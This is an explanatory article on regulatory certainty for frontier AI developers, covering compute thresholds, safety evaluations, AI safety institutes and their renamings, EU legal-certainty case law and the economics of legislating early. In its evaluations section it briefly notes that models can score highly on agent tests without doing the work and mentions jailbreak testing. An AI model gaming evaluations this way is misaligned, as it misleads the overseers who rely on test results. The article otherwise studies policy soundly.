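# Regulatory certainty for frontier AI developers and the role of AI safety institutes

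## Frontier AI developers and the government institutes that test their models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Since 2023, some legislatures have given these companies legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Ministries have also set up technical bodies, most of them called "AI safety institutes", that test the models and study their risks. Most of these institutes have no legal power over the companies, so they can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees.

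### What counts as a frontier model

Governments first agreed on a description of the frontier at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The declaration they signed, quoted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), covers "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", as well as narrower systems with dangerous abilities. That wording suits a diplomatic text but is of little use to a company's lawyer, because the standard set by "today's most advanced models" changes every few months and nobody knows exactly what a model can do until its training is over.

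Legislators have therefore settled on a stand-in, the amount of computation that goes into training, which engineers count in single arithmetic operations. For the networks behind current language models there is a standard approximation:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in use at each step, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 34 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25.

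This measure is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and an outsider with access to the hardware records can check it. More computation has generally produced more capable models. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms, and many laws add a revenue threshold to make sure of this.

With a threshold based on training computation, a company can easily tell whether a law applies to it, but the threshold tracks risk less well each year unless somebody revises it. Computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer operations. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers and give it much of the large model's ability while staying well below the threshold. Computation that a model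 uses after training, while it works on a user's problem, usually doesn't count.

### Evaluations and safety frameworks

Developers and governments rely on evaluations to judge whether a model is dangerous, because its size alone is not enough to tell. Araujo and colleagues define evaluations as techniques that test AI systems across tasks to understand their behaviour and capabilities. Safety evaluations test for capabilities that could do serious harm.

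To assess the risk of cyberattack, testers write tasks that resemble parts of a real attack, such as finding a flaw in a program and then exploiting it. They give the model the tools a human attacker would have, run it on each task many times and count the successes. Then they compare the success rate with that of human experts, with that of earlier models, or with a level set in advance. Testers can't safely run a whole biological attack, so they often measure "uplift", which is how much better people do on a related task with the model's help than without it. By May 2024 the British institute had tested models in four areas: cyberattack, expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, autonomous action over many steps, and resistance to "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards.

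Test results are hard to interpret. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails may have been prompted badly or given too little time, so a reassuring result is always weaker evidence than an alarming one. A model can also get a high score without doing the work, a problem the US institute discusses in a post on its research blog, "Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations". The statistical methods are also unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, lists among its recent publications a paper arguing that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model when they analyse their results.

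Evaluations affect what a developer does through its safety framework, a document in which the developer sets out how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. The framework is mainly a set of conditional promises. For example, a company may promise that if tests show a model could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, it will not release the model without certain safeguards and will guard the model's files against theft to a certain standard. Leading companies published safety policies of this general kind in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, and some laws now require a safety framework.

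Araujo and colleagues say one reason the institutes took up evaluations is that a test result can trigger an action agreed beforehand. This arrangement is weaker in a voluntary framework, where the company picks the threshold, runs the test and grades it. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates the model before release, partly addresses this weakness.

### Regulators, standards bodies and institutes

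Three kinds of public body can be involved in overseeing frontier AI developers, and much of the disagreement about AI safety institutes arises because people expect one kind to do another's job.

A regulator can impose binding rules on companies and punish those that break them. A standards body writes methods, such as how to measure something or document a process, which are voluntary until a legislature, regulator or customer requires them. An AI safety institute tests models and gives advice. In most countries, if it finds something alarming, it can only tell the developer, ministers or the public.

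ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the American AI institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and prescribes national standards. The highway agency therefore both tests and regulates, while the AI institute has only part of that job. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, as are the standards it helps industry to write, according to NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people want a place to go to ask whether a model is safe, but added, "we're not going to regulate it," in remarks reproduced in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

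The categories of safety institute, standards body and regulator overlap in practice. The US institute is part of NIST, a standards body. The EU's AI Office is a regulator with a safety unit, and it sends representatives to the institutes' international meetings as if it were one of them.

### The first wave

Britain created the first AI safety institute, largely by renaming an existing task force. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley summit. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the "first wave", and their October 2024 description is still the clearest account of what the founders intended,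 though it is now dated.

They found that the institutes were all governmental, technical and focused on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy at large. Each had three functions (research, standards and cooperation with other bodies), and evaluations were central to all three. None had catch-all responsibility for AI, a large bureaucracy or regulatory powers. They think these absences helped the institutes, because a small body that hands out no money or penalties can move quickly, stay out of political fights and hire well. The British and American institutes, for example, recruited Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, two prominent safety researchers.

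Araujo and colleagues also suggest, in tension with this account, that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because a company that refused might face stronger enforcement later. If that's right, institutes without powers of their own had leverage because regulation might follow, and they have less of it once a government announces that it won't regulate. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. In autumn 2024 the oldest institute was less than a year old, and only the British one had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Japan's had said it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on the work of others.

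Critics were already complaining that the institutes specialised too narrowly and neglected fairness or competitiveness, that they duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and that they were too close to the companies they tested.

Other governments copied the idea loosely. By autumn 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with something like an institute: the first three plus the EU, Singapore, Canada and France. South Korea opened one that November. China had an "AI Safety Network", but with little visible government involvement. Araujo and colleagues also raised the possibility of a second wave that would give innovation as much weight as safety, and pointed to France, which had turned the next summit in the Bletchley series into an "AI Action Summit".

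### New names

The British and American institutes, two of the three in the first wave, then changed their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI.

The American change took longer to settle. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to keep the word "safety" in the new name. ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) then reported that Lutnick had announced on 3 June that the US AI Safety Institute would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed within NIST, according to NIST's notice (2025), and continued to test models. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described the difference as a greater emphasis on the potential of commercial AI.

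The second American renaming resulted from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. A day later, NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), keeping the original publication date. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's page for the centre doesn't date the change, but it almost certainly happened in the two weeks between the order and that report.

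CAISI and CAISSI are the same body, and NIST still uses both names on its web pages. Recent US government documents use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability.

| Jurisdiction | Current name | Founded | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
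| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry |
| European Union | AI Office (a regulator with a safety unit) | 2024 | European Commission |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
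| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute (the Digital Trust Centre, which opened in 2022) | 2024 | Infocomm Media Development Authority, at Nanyang Technological University |

The parent body listed in the American row may not be the one giving instructions. ABC News reported in November 2026 that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The institutes' international network has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

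### Who can say whether a duty has been met?

Suppose a law obliges a frontier developer to follow its own safety framework, which promises extra safeguards once a model gives "significant" uplift to someone trying to build a biological weapon. There is no agreed way to measure that uplift, whereas a carmaker can look up which dummy and speed a crash test uses and which readings count as a failure. NIST is drafting a method, under the title *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027.

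For now, two competent evaluators could test the same model in good faith and disagree about whether it had crossed a legal threshold, and the company could not know beforehand which of them a court or regulator would believe. The duty would be unpredictable even if the statute were clearly worded, because a legal duty is predictable only if someone competent can say whether the developer has met it. The institutes are the public bodies with the most practice at testing frontier models, but most of them have no authority to make that judgment. This raises the question of whether they should have that authority and, if not, who should.

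## What regulatory certainty means

Knowing who will judge compliance is only part of what a frontier developer needs before it can plan around a law. People use "regulatory certainty" loosely, sometimes to mean little more than fewer rules. A more useful definition ties it to four questions that a company's lawyer might ask:

1. What must we do?
2. How long will the rule last?
3. Does it hold in every jurisdiction where we operate?
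4. Who decides whether we have complied, and on what grounds?

A developer has regulatory certainty to the extent that it can answer these questions in advance. A large training run takes months and a data centre can take years to build, so a developer that first gets an answer from a court judgment gets it too late to change either. A law can also answer one of the questions and leave the others open. A Californian statute may specify exactly what a company must publish, but the company can't tell from it whether Congress will override the statute next year or whether the EU will require something different.

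### Strict, lax and absent rules

A developer can have good answers to all four questions and still face a bad rule. A statute ordering companies to delete every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be perfectly clear but harsh. A statute requiring each developer to publish a safety statement every January, with the content left entirely to the company, would also be clear, and cheap to comply with, but it would probably make nobody safer. A strict, stable, uniform rule gives a trade association the certainty it asked for, even if the association wanted something else.

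Having no AI law gives a developer more freedom, but leaves it with poor answers to most of the four questions. General law on negligence, product liability and consumer protection still applies, and courts work out only after the event what it requires of an AI company. The legislature may also act at any time, most likely in a hurry after an accident. A company may still reasonably prefer this position to a burdensome statute because of the freedom it gives.

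### Fuller's king and the EU's judges

The idea that people should be able to know the law before they act is much older than AI. In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) explained it through Rex, an inept king who fails to make law in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists them: deciding every case ad hoc, keeping the rules from the people bound by them, legislating retroactively, writing rules nobody understands, making contradictory rules, demanding the impossible, changing the rules so often that nobody can act on them, and administering them differently from how he announced them.

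Fuller held that a total failure in any one of these directions leaves a ruler with no legal system. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022), a set of course notes, contrasts this with H. L. A. Hart's view that a rule is law if it meets the legal system's tests of validity, such as passage by Congress and a president's signature. A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it can't plan around an unintelligible statute whether or not the statute counts as law.

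AI regulation can fail in ways similar to Rex's laws. A duty to prove that a model could never help a criminal is clear, but no evaluation could satisfy it. Rex contradicted himself, whereas a frontier developer answers to many legislatures, and two of them can pass laws that are each sensible but impossible to obey together. Fuller also argued that his requirements are neutral across a wide range of legislative aims. They therefore don't help a legislature decide how much safety to demand.

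The idea is enforceable in EU law because legal certainty is a general principle that binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reviews legislation against it. Under the usual formula, found in *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), rules should be clear and precise so that individuals can "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are" and act accordingly. *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009) adds that people must be able to foresee how a rule will apply, and that courts should enforce this more strictly when the rule has financial consequences. *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law* (Diaz Abad, 2023) reproduces a 2017 judgment that requires EU legislation to define offences and their penalties clearly. A developer fined for breaching an EU duty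 too unclear to understand could therefore argue in court that the duty violated legal certainty.

A legal certainty challenge to a computation threshold for AI models might not succeed. Afton made MMT, a manganese fuel additive, which the EU limited to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. When the EU set these limits, there was no settled method for testing MMT's harms, and the conclusions of industry studies depended on whether carmakers or MMT producers had done them. Afton called the limit a de facto ban. The Court of Justice upheld it, saying that the legislature has broad discretion in "an area of evolving and complex technology". It also rejected the complaint about legal certainty, because the text was clear that the results of a future test method would govern any revision of the limit. A computation threshold is in much the same position,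 because legislators chose the number before anyone could measure the danger directly.

### Rules, standards and safe harbours

Someone has to decide exactly what a law requires, either before people act or afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis, calls a law a rule if its content is fixed beforehand and a standard if a court or regulator decides the content when judging past conduct. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) treats the degree of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can be crude and a court applying a standard can draw very fine distinctions.

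Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and to apply. In a simplified form, a rule is the cheaper choice when

$$W_R - W_S < n\,(a_S - a_R) + m\,(e_S - e_R)$$

where *W* is the cost of writing the law, *a* is what it costs a company to work out how the law applies to one planned action, *n* is the number of such actions, *e* is the cost of deciding one dispute and *m* is the number of disputes. The subscripts stand for rule and standard. Speed limits pass this test easily, because millions of drivers rely on them every day.

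A duty to report a serious incident within 72 hours is an example of a rule. It is easy to write because the legislature only has to pick a number, and it hardly matters whether 60 or 80 hours would have been slightly better. The company can put the deadline in its emergency plan, and a judge can check compliance by comparing the times of the incident and the report. But the rule still contains a standard if the statute doesn't define "serious incident" or say whether the 72 hours start when the incident happens or when the company learns of it.

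A duty to "take reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm is a pure standard. After something has gone wrong, a court asks what a careful developer would have done, probably by looking at what was known at the time, what competitors did and what further precautions would have cost. In an old industry, companies can predict the answer fairly well from past judgments. Frontier AI has almost no such judgments, so the first defendant will learn what the duty required from the outcome of its own case. If serious accidents stay rare, the courts will be slow to produce more judgments.

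On cost alone, the core safety duty still looks like a poor subject for detailed rules. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so *n* is small. Writing a good rule would require knowing which safeguards work, which nobody fully does, and the legislature would have to pay to write a new one whenever the technology changed. But *a* may be enormous under a standard, because legal advice can't reveal how the first court will rule. Kaplow also notes that people are more likely to act in line with the law when they can cheaply find out what it requires. This matters here because money can't repair the harm, so it is far more important that developers act carefully beforehand than that a court reaches the correct verdict later.

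Developers can evade rules and standards in different ways. A company can train a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a threshold of 10^26. A standard would still cover that model, but the developer knows much better than the court what a precaution would have cost, and has a reason to exaggerate the cost.

A safe harbour combines a standard with specific rules. The law sets a general duty but also lists steps that count as meeting it. For example, a statute could require reasonable care and specify that a developer has met that duty if it ran a named set of tests and applied any safeguards the results showed were necessary.

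### Four hard cases

An outright ban can give a developer a great deal of certainty if it is worded precisely. If a legislature prohibits all training runs above 10^27 operations, the developer knows what it must not do, and a court can settle most disputes from hardware records. A ban on "superintelligence" would be very unclear, because researchers and the US government mean different things by the word. Even with a well-drafted national ban, the developer doesn't know whether other countries will follow or, if they don't, how long the first country will keep its ban.

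If the law combines a vague duty with a published safe harbour, a developer that wants certainty can meet the safe harbour's conditions, and one that has a better idea can follow it and be judged under the general standard. This works only if the conditions are precise. A condition such as "follow industry best practice" would only move the vagueness from the duty to the safe harbour. The degree of certainty also depends on whether compliance settles the question or creates a presumption that a claimant can rebut, and on whether courts in other jurisdictions will respect it. Most companies will probably do only what the safe harbour requires, so in practice whoever writes its conditions sets the level of safety.

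When a duty is precise but its start date keeps moving, as has happened with the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, developers know what they will have to do but not when. A company that prepared for the original date has spent money that a slower rival saved, and after one postponement every company has a reason to wait for the next. Delay is defensible if the testing methods aren't ready, because keeping the original date would impose a duty that nobody could show they had met.

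Published dates also bind governments less than they appear to. Plantanol, a German company, sold a diesel blend made largely from rapeseed oil, under a tax exemption that was due to last until the end of 2009. A new law confirmed that date in August 2006, but in December the legislature withdrew the exemption from 1 January 2007, two weeks later. The company said that its local tax office was still unaware of the change in January and that the new forms were unavailable until mid-March. It temporarily stopped trading that July. The CJEU held that the principle of legal certainty does not stop a legislature from amending a law before a date it has announced, even without exceptional circumstances. The national court had to decide whether a "prudent and circumspect" business could have foreseen the change. There were several signs that it could, including a November 2005 coalition agreement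 that announced the plan, but the August law was evidence to the contrary. Lawyers for an AI company should therefore follow parties' published plans as well as statutes when judging whether a date will hold.

A voluntary accord that every company signs is the hardest case to classify. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would stay within them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint position paper on Britain's planned AI bill, called these promises sensible but warned that not all would translate easily into binding requirements. Such accords, including the American one of 2026, do well on geography because a company can apply one promise worldwide, but they do worse on the other three questions. Signatories often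 decide for themselves what the promise requires, they can usually leave, and nobody has clear authority to rule that a signatory has broken the accord, although a consumer regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

A voluntary accord may be a good guide to what companies will do, perhaps a better one than a statute that is being challenged in court. But regulatory certainty requires companies to know their obligations, and under an accord each signatory can only predict that its competitors' goodwill will last and that the government will stay satisfied with the arrangement.

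### When stability and clarity pull apart

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and, to reassure investors, promises not to change it for five years. Suppose also, for illustration, that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every year. After five years, a developer could match the performance of a model trained at the threshold with 10^26 / 2^5 operations, or about 3 × 10^24, and the law would not apply to the new model. If computing also gets cheaper, ordinary models may exceed the threshold. The company could still answer all four questions, but the rule would cover the wrong models.

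A rule can also become unclear if its wording stays the same while the system around it changes. In the Court of Justice case *Gebroeders van Es Douane Agenten BV v Inspecteur der Invoerrechten en Accijnzen* (1996), Dutch customs officers had charged about 1.2 million guilders on four consignments of maize residue under a 1974 regulation that set exact limits for starch and protein. The EU had replaced the surrounding customs categories in 1988, but the Commission had never updated the regulation to match. The court refused to let customs apply it to later imports, because traders could no longer tell what it covered. A precise AI rule could become unclear in the same way if it referred to a benchmark or training method that developers had abandoned.

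One solution is the approach in the fuel additive law, which set a limit, ordered the Commission to develop a test method and report by the end of 2012, and allowed an increase only if the resulting risk assessment justified it. Afton couldn't know the future limit, but it could know who would change it and what evidence would count. The Tony Blair Institute similarly recommends that Britain keep thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats mostly out of primary legislation and delegate them to competent, well-resourced authorities. It also wants a clear timeline for any later bill, to give developers regulatory certainty. But an agency can usually change a number faster than a parliament can, so delegation requires developers to trust the procedure and the people running it. Requiring the agency to give notice and publish its reasons would reduce the risk of relying on them.

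Uniformity can also conflict with stability. If a federal statute preempts state laws, companies that have spent two years adapting to those laws lose some of that investment, even though a single national rule is simpler to follow afterward.

Elina Paunio's *Beyond Predictability* treats legal certainty as a balance between stability and flexibility, and distinguishes formal certainty (whether the law is predictable) from substantive certainty (whether legal decisions are acceptable). The four questions concern formal certainty, but acceptability affects how long a rule lasts. A law that requires almost nothing of frontier developers may be clear, but voters would be unlikely to tolerate it for long after a serious accident. A developer that lobbies for such a law may know what it must do today but be less sure how long the rule will last.

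## The argument for settling developers' obligations early

Some frontier developers, and some of the researchers who want to regulate them, think legislatures should settle developers' duties soon. The argument has five premises:

1. Legislatures will probably impose binding duties on frontier developers anyway.
2. Until they do, not knowing the duties is costly.
3. Governments already know enough to write sensible duties.
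4. Companies can build duties into their work more cheaply now than they can add them later.
5. A law stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal law, is the fullest statement of this position from a developer. It relies on most of these premises, though it isn't organised around them.

### Are binding duties likely anyway?

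As evidence, OpenAI says that California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier AI laws with similar core requirements. Even governments that wanted to wait have expected to legislate eventually. The UK government's 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, predicted that every country would need to legislate on AI "once understanding of risk has matured".

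A prediction that regulation is inevitable isn't much use to a company without a date or any detail about the rules. Nearly three years later, neither Britain nor the US federal government has a frontier AI statute. A developer that had prepared in 2024 for a British law would still be waiting for it. Companies may also have a tactical reason to call regulation inevitable, since doing so lets them argue about which rules to have and skip the question of whether to have any.

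For the largest American developers, though, the premise is already true, because they can't realistically avoid doing business in California and New York. They still don't know whether a national law will replace the state duties, or what it would require instead.

### The value of waiting

The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck helped to show that the usual rule for investment, to go ahead if the expected benefits exceed the cost, is often wrong. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) explains that the rule fails when a company can't get its money back and can postpone the decision. The company then holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by investing. In his example, a widget factory is worth $300 if the company builds it at once, but the opportunity is worth $386 if the company first waits a year to see whether the price of widgets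 goes up or down, so being able to wait is worth $86.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that doesn't know what the law will require. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is considering a programme to test its models for dangerous capabilities. The programme costs $100 million, none of it recoverable. Next year a new law will either accept this kind of testing or require a different kind, with equal probability. If the law accepts it, the programme will be worth $180 million at that point. If not, it will be worth only $40 million, as an internal check. (The company would have to pay for the other kind of testing in any case, so that cost drops out.) Building now also brings a benefit worth $15 million today, because the company catches some flaws a year sooner. With a discount rate of 10%, the values in millions of dollars are:

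$$\text{Build now} = -100 + 15 + \frac{0.5 \times 180 + 0.5 \times 40}{1.1} = 15$$

$$\text{Wait} = \frac{0.5 \times (180 - 100)}{1.1} \approx 36$$

The company would make a profit by building now, but waiting is worth about $21 million more because the company avoids spending $100 million on the wrong programme. So it waits, and for a year it releases models without these tests.

If the chance that the law will accept the programme rises to 90%, building now is worth slightly more than waiting ($65.9 million against $65.5 million). A government can therefore bring investment forward before it passes anything, as long as companies believe its drafts will become law. Even at a 50% chance, the company should build at once if the first-year benefit, which it would lose by waiting, is more than about $36 million.

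In this example the company loses little from the uncertainty. If the government announced the law today, with the same odds, the opportunity would be worth about $39 million on average, only $3 million more than if the company had to wait a year to find out. Most of the loss falls on the public, which goes without a year of testing that the company would otherwise have done.

Companies also have options besides committing fully now or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how businesses adopt AI, includes a small pilot, which lets a company learn something while it puts off the main commitment. A developer could likewise hire a few good testers, who would be useful under almost any law, and leave the expensive facilities until later.

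### Does policy uncertainty reduce investment?

The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. Gulen and Ion's *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (2016) compared firms' capital spending with an index of uncertainty about economic policy and found that firms invested less when uncertainty was high. When the index doubles, quarterly investment rates fall by about 8.7% on average, according to Purdue University's summary of the research, *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The effect can last up to eight quarters. It is stronger for firms whose investments are hard to reverse, as the theory predicts.

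This supports the second premise only in a general way, and the 8.7% figure can't be applied to a delayed AI bill. The index draws on newspaper coverage, expiring tax laws and disagreement among forecasters, so it covers far more than regulation. It also nearly tripled during the 2008–09 financial crisis, when firms had many other reasons to cut spending.

Making policy more certain also has a cost. Choi, Schlom and Zhu (2026), in *Providing Certainty*, analyse a government that wants a company to invest now, although the company would rather wait for information. In their opening example, an investment costs 6 and earns 1 in each of two periods, so the company needs an average subsidy of 4 to break even. Each unit of subsidy costs the government either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The cheapest plan is to pay 8 if subsidies turn out cheap and nothing if they turn out expensive. But if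 the government can't make payment depend on when the company invested, the company will wait to find out whether subsidies are cheap. To prevent this, the government must promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one. The average subsidy is still 4, so the company is no better off, but the government's expected cost rises from 4 to 5.5.

A promise not to change a safety rule has a similar drawback to a promise not to change a subsidy. It encourages companies to invest early because it stops the government from responding fully to what it learns later. The government may learn a great deal about frontier AI in a year, so a long freeze could give up a lot of flexibility in return for early compliance.

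### Have developers held back?

Uncertainty doesn't seem to have deterred frontier developers and their backers, who committed hundreds of billions of dollars when nobody knew what federal law would require. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) reported in February that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expected about $650 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $359 billion in 2025. By the end of April, Fortune's *Big tech hyperscalers will spend 700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (2026) gave a headline figure of $700 billion.

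Option theory can explain this. Pindyck notes that a firm may have to invest quickly if a competitor could take the market first, and frontier developers plainly believe they are in that position. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where the first-year benefit is very large. Data centres also carry fairly little legal risk, because a company can use the same chips to run a different model if the law rules out the first one.

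Legal uncertainty hasn't stopped developers from expanding, so the case for early legislation shouldn't rest on the claim that it has. It is more plausible that uncertainty delays spending on particular safety measures, such as a testing programme that the law might not recognise, but figures for total capital spending can't show whether it does.

The businesses that use AI may have more to lose, since many of them can put off adopting it. Surveys of these businesses are easy to misread. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports EU data from 2025 in which 7.5% of medium-sized firms and 8.1% of large ones gave unclear legal consequences as a reason for not using AI. The Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry gives 53.6% from the same survey. The figures differ mostly because they are percentages of different groups. The higher one counts only firms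 that had considered using AI, which were just 11.1% of firms with at least ten staff, so it amounts to about 6% of all firms of that size.

By either measure, lack of expertise was a more common obstacle. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found the same in a separate survey of about 6,000 firms. A quarter cited a shortage of AI skills, while 19% cited concerns about data, privacy and ethics, a category that only partly overlaps with legal uncertainty. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* also blames scarce capital and skills more than the EU's AI Act.

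Passing a law doesn't necessarily end uncertainty about what developers must do. After the EU had enacted the AI Act, surveys cited in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) still linked hesitant investment to doubts about what the Act requires.

A frontier safety law also probably wouldn't answer these businesses' questions. The UK government described a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model. The tool discriminates against an applicant, and the firm would probably be liable under equality law, although it had little chance of finding the flaw. The firm needs a rule on how the developer, the toolmaker and the user share liability. A statute on biological weapons and cyberattacks wouldn't provide one, and most proposals for frontier legislation don't address the issue.

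### Is enough known to write the duties?

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change its course fairly easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

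In February 2024 the UK government decided to wait before introducing binding measures. It argued that acting too soon, even with highly targeted measures, could fail to address the risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. A ministerial statement that month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), added that such measures could place undue burdens on businesses. The government would consider legislating only if voluntary measures and existing legal powers weren't enough and it had found interventions that would significantly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition. In the meantime, it would rely on companies' voluntary commitments and on its new AI Safety Institute to find out what the models could do.

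This was a reasonable position when the institute was three months old. But the government gave no date or test for deciding when understanding had "matured", so developers couldn't predict when the waiting would end. The government also conceded that developers of highly capable general-purpose systems "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities", and that its institute wouldn't declare any system safe because the available techniques might not justify it. If legislation must wait until testers can declare a system safe, it may wait indefinitely. The second half of Collingridge's dilemma, that delay makes control harder, received much less attention.

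Early rules do go out of date, however. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of reasoning models, which gain much of their ability by practising on problems in a further stage of training. Legislators designed many thresholds before this method appeared, and those thresholds would have missed some models clearly at the frontier. Ball also points out that developers now change their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say which version a law covers. Ball would regulate the companies that build frontier models, since a company is easier to identify and changes less often.

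Tests based on the company can have gaps too. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act, a pending federal bill. But he notes that its strictest tier covers only companies that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion and still fall outside that tier because it had nothing to sell yet.

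One reply to Collingridge is to pass a framework statute that sets general duties and delegates the technical detail. King argues that today's technical safety standards don't belong in a statute, because they will become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". Even the choice to regulate models may prove wrong, since much of the risk could come from how other companies customise and deploy them. King prefers a law that specifies who will judge a developer's safety practices and leaves the criteria to people who can update them.

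Legislators can also make thresholds revisable. King criticises the bill for letting officials raise its computation threshold but not lower it as algorithms improve. King would allow both and add benchmark scores as a second trigger. The UK government had suggested a similar moving threshold in 2024, combining training computation with tests of capability.

A sunset clause goes further and ends the law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This protects against a bad rule surviving through neglect, but it undermines the reason for legislating early. As the date approaches, companies, like the developer in the worked example, again have a reason to postpone anything that only the current law makes worthwhile. The index that Gulen and Ion used includes expiring tax laws as a sign of uncertainty. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force unless the legislature changes it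 keeps much of the benefit and is less disruptive.

Legislatures also need less knowledge to impose some duties than others. They can require incident reports, protection for whistleblowers or a published safety framework without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, and incident reports would help them find out. The Tony Blair Institute took this view of the planned British bill. It thought the bill should build regulatory capacity and improve the science of evaluating models, and should not be rushed. The third premise is therefore fairly strong for duties to disclose and report, but weak for a fixed numerical limit on acceptable risk.

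### Are duties cheaper to build in early?

The fourth premise is plausible for anything physical or deeply embedded. Suppose a developer can design a new data centre to make its models' files very hard to steal for an extra $20 million, or rebuild it to the same standard a year later for $60 million. With a 10% discount rate, building the protection in is cheaper if the chance that the law will require it is above

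$$\frac{20 \times 1.1}{60} \approx 37\%$$

The figures are again invented, but they show how much this premise depends on the first. The law has to be likely to require this particular protection, not just likely to pass. A company that guesses wrong pays for the protection it chose and then for the one the law requires.

The premise is probably false for other duties. A company can start publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers at any time, for about the same cost. Dangerous-capability tests may get cheaper and better as the methods mature, so a company that waits may save money. This doesn't justify delaying the law itself, because a legislature can announce a duty now and enforce it later. OpenAI proposes this for government testing, which would become compulsory only once the testing body had the staff and equipment to do it.

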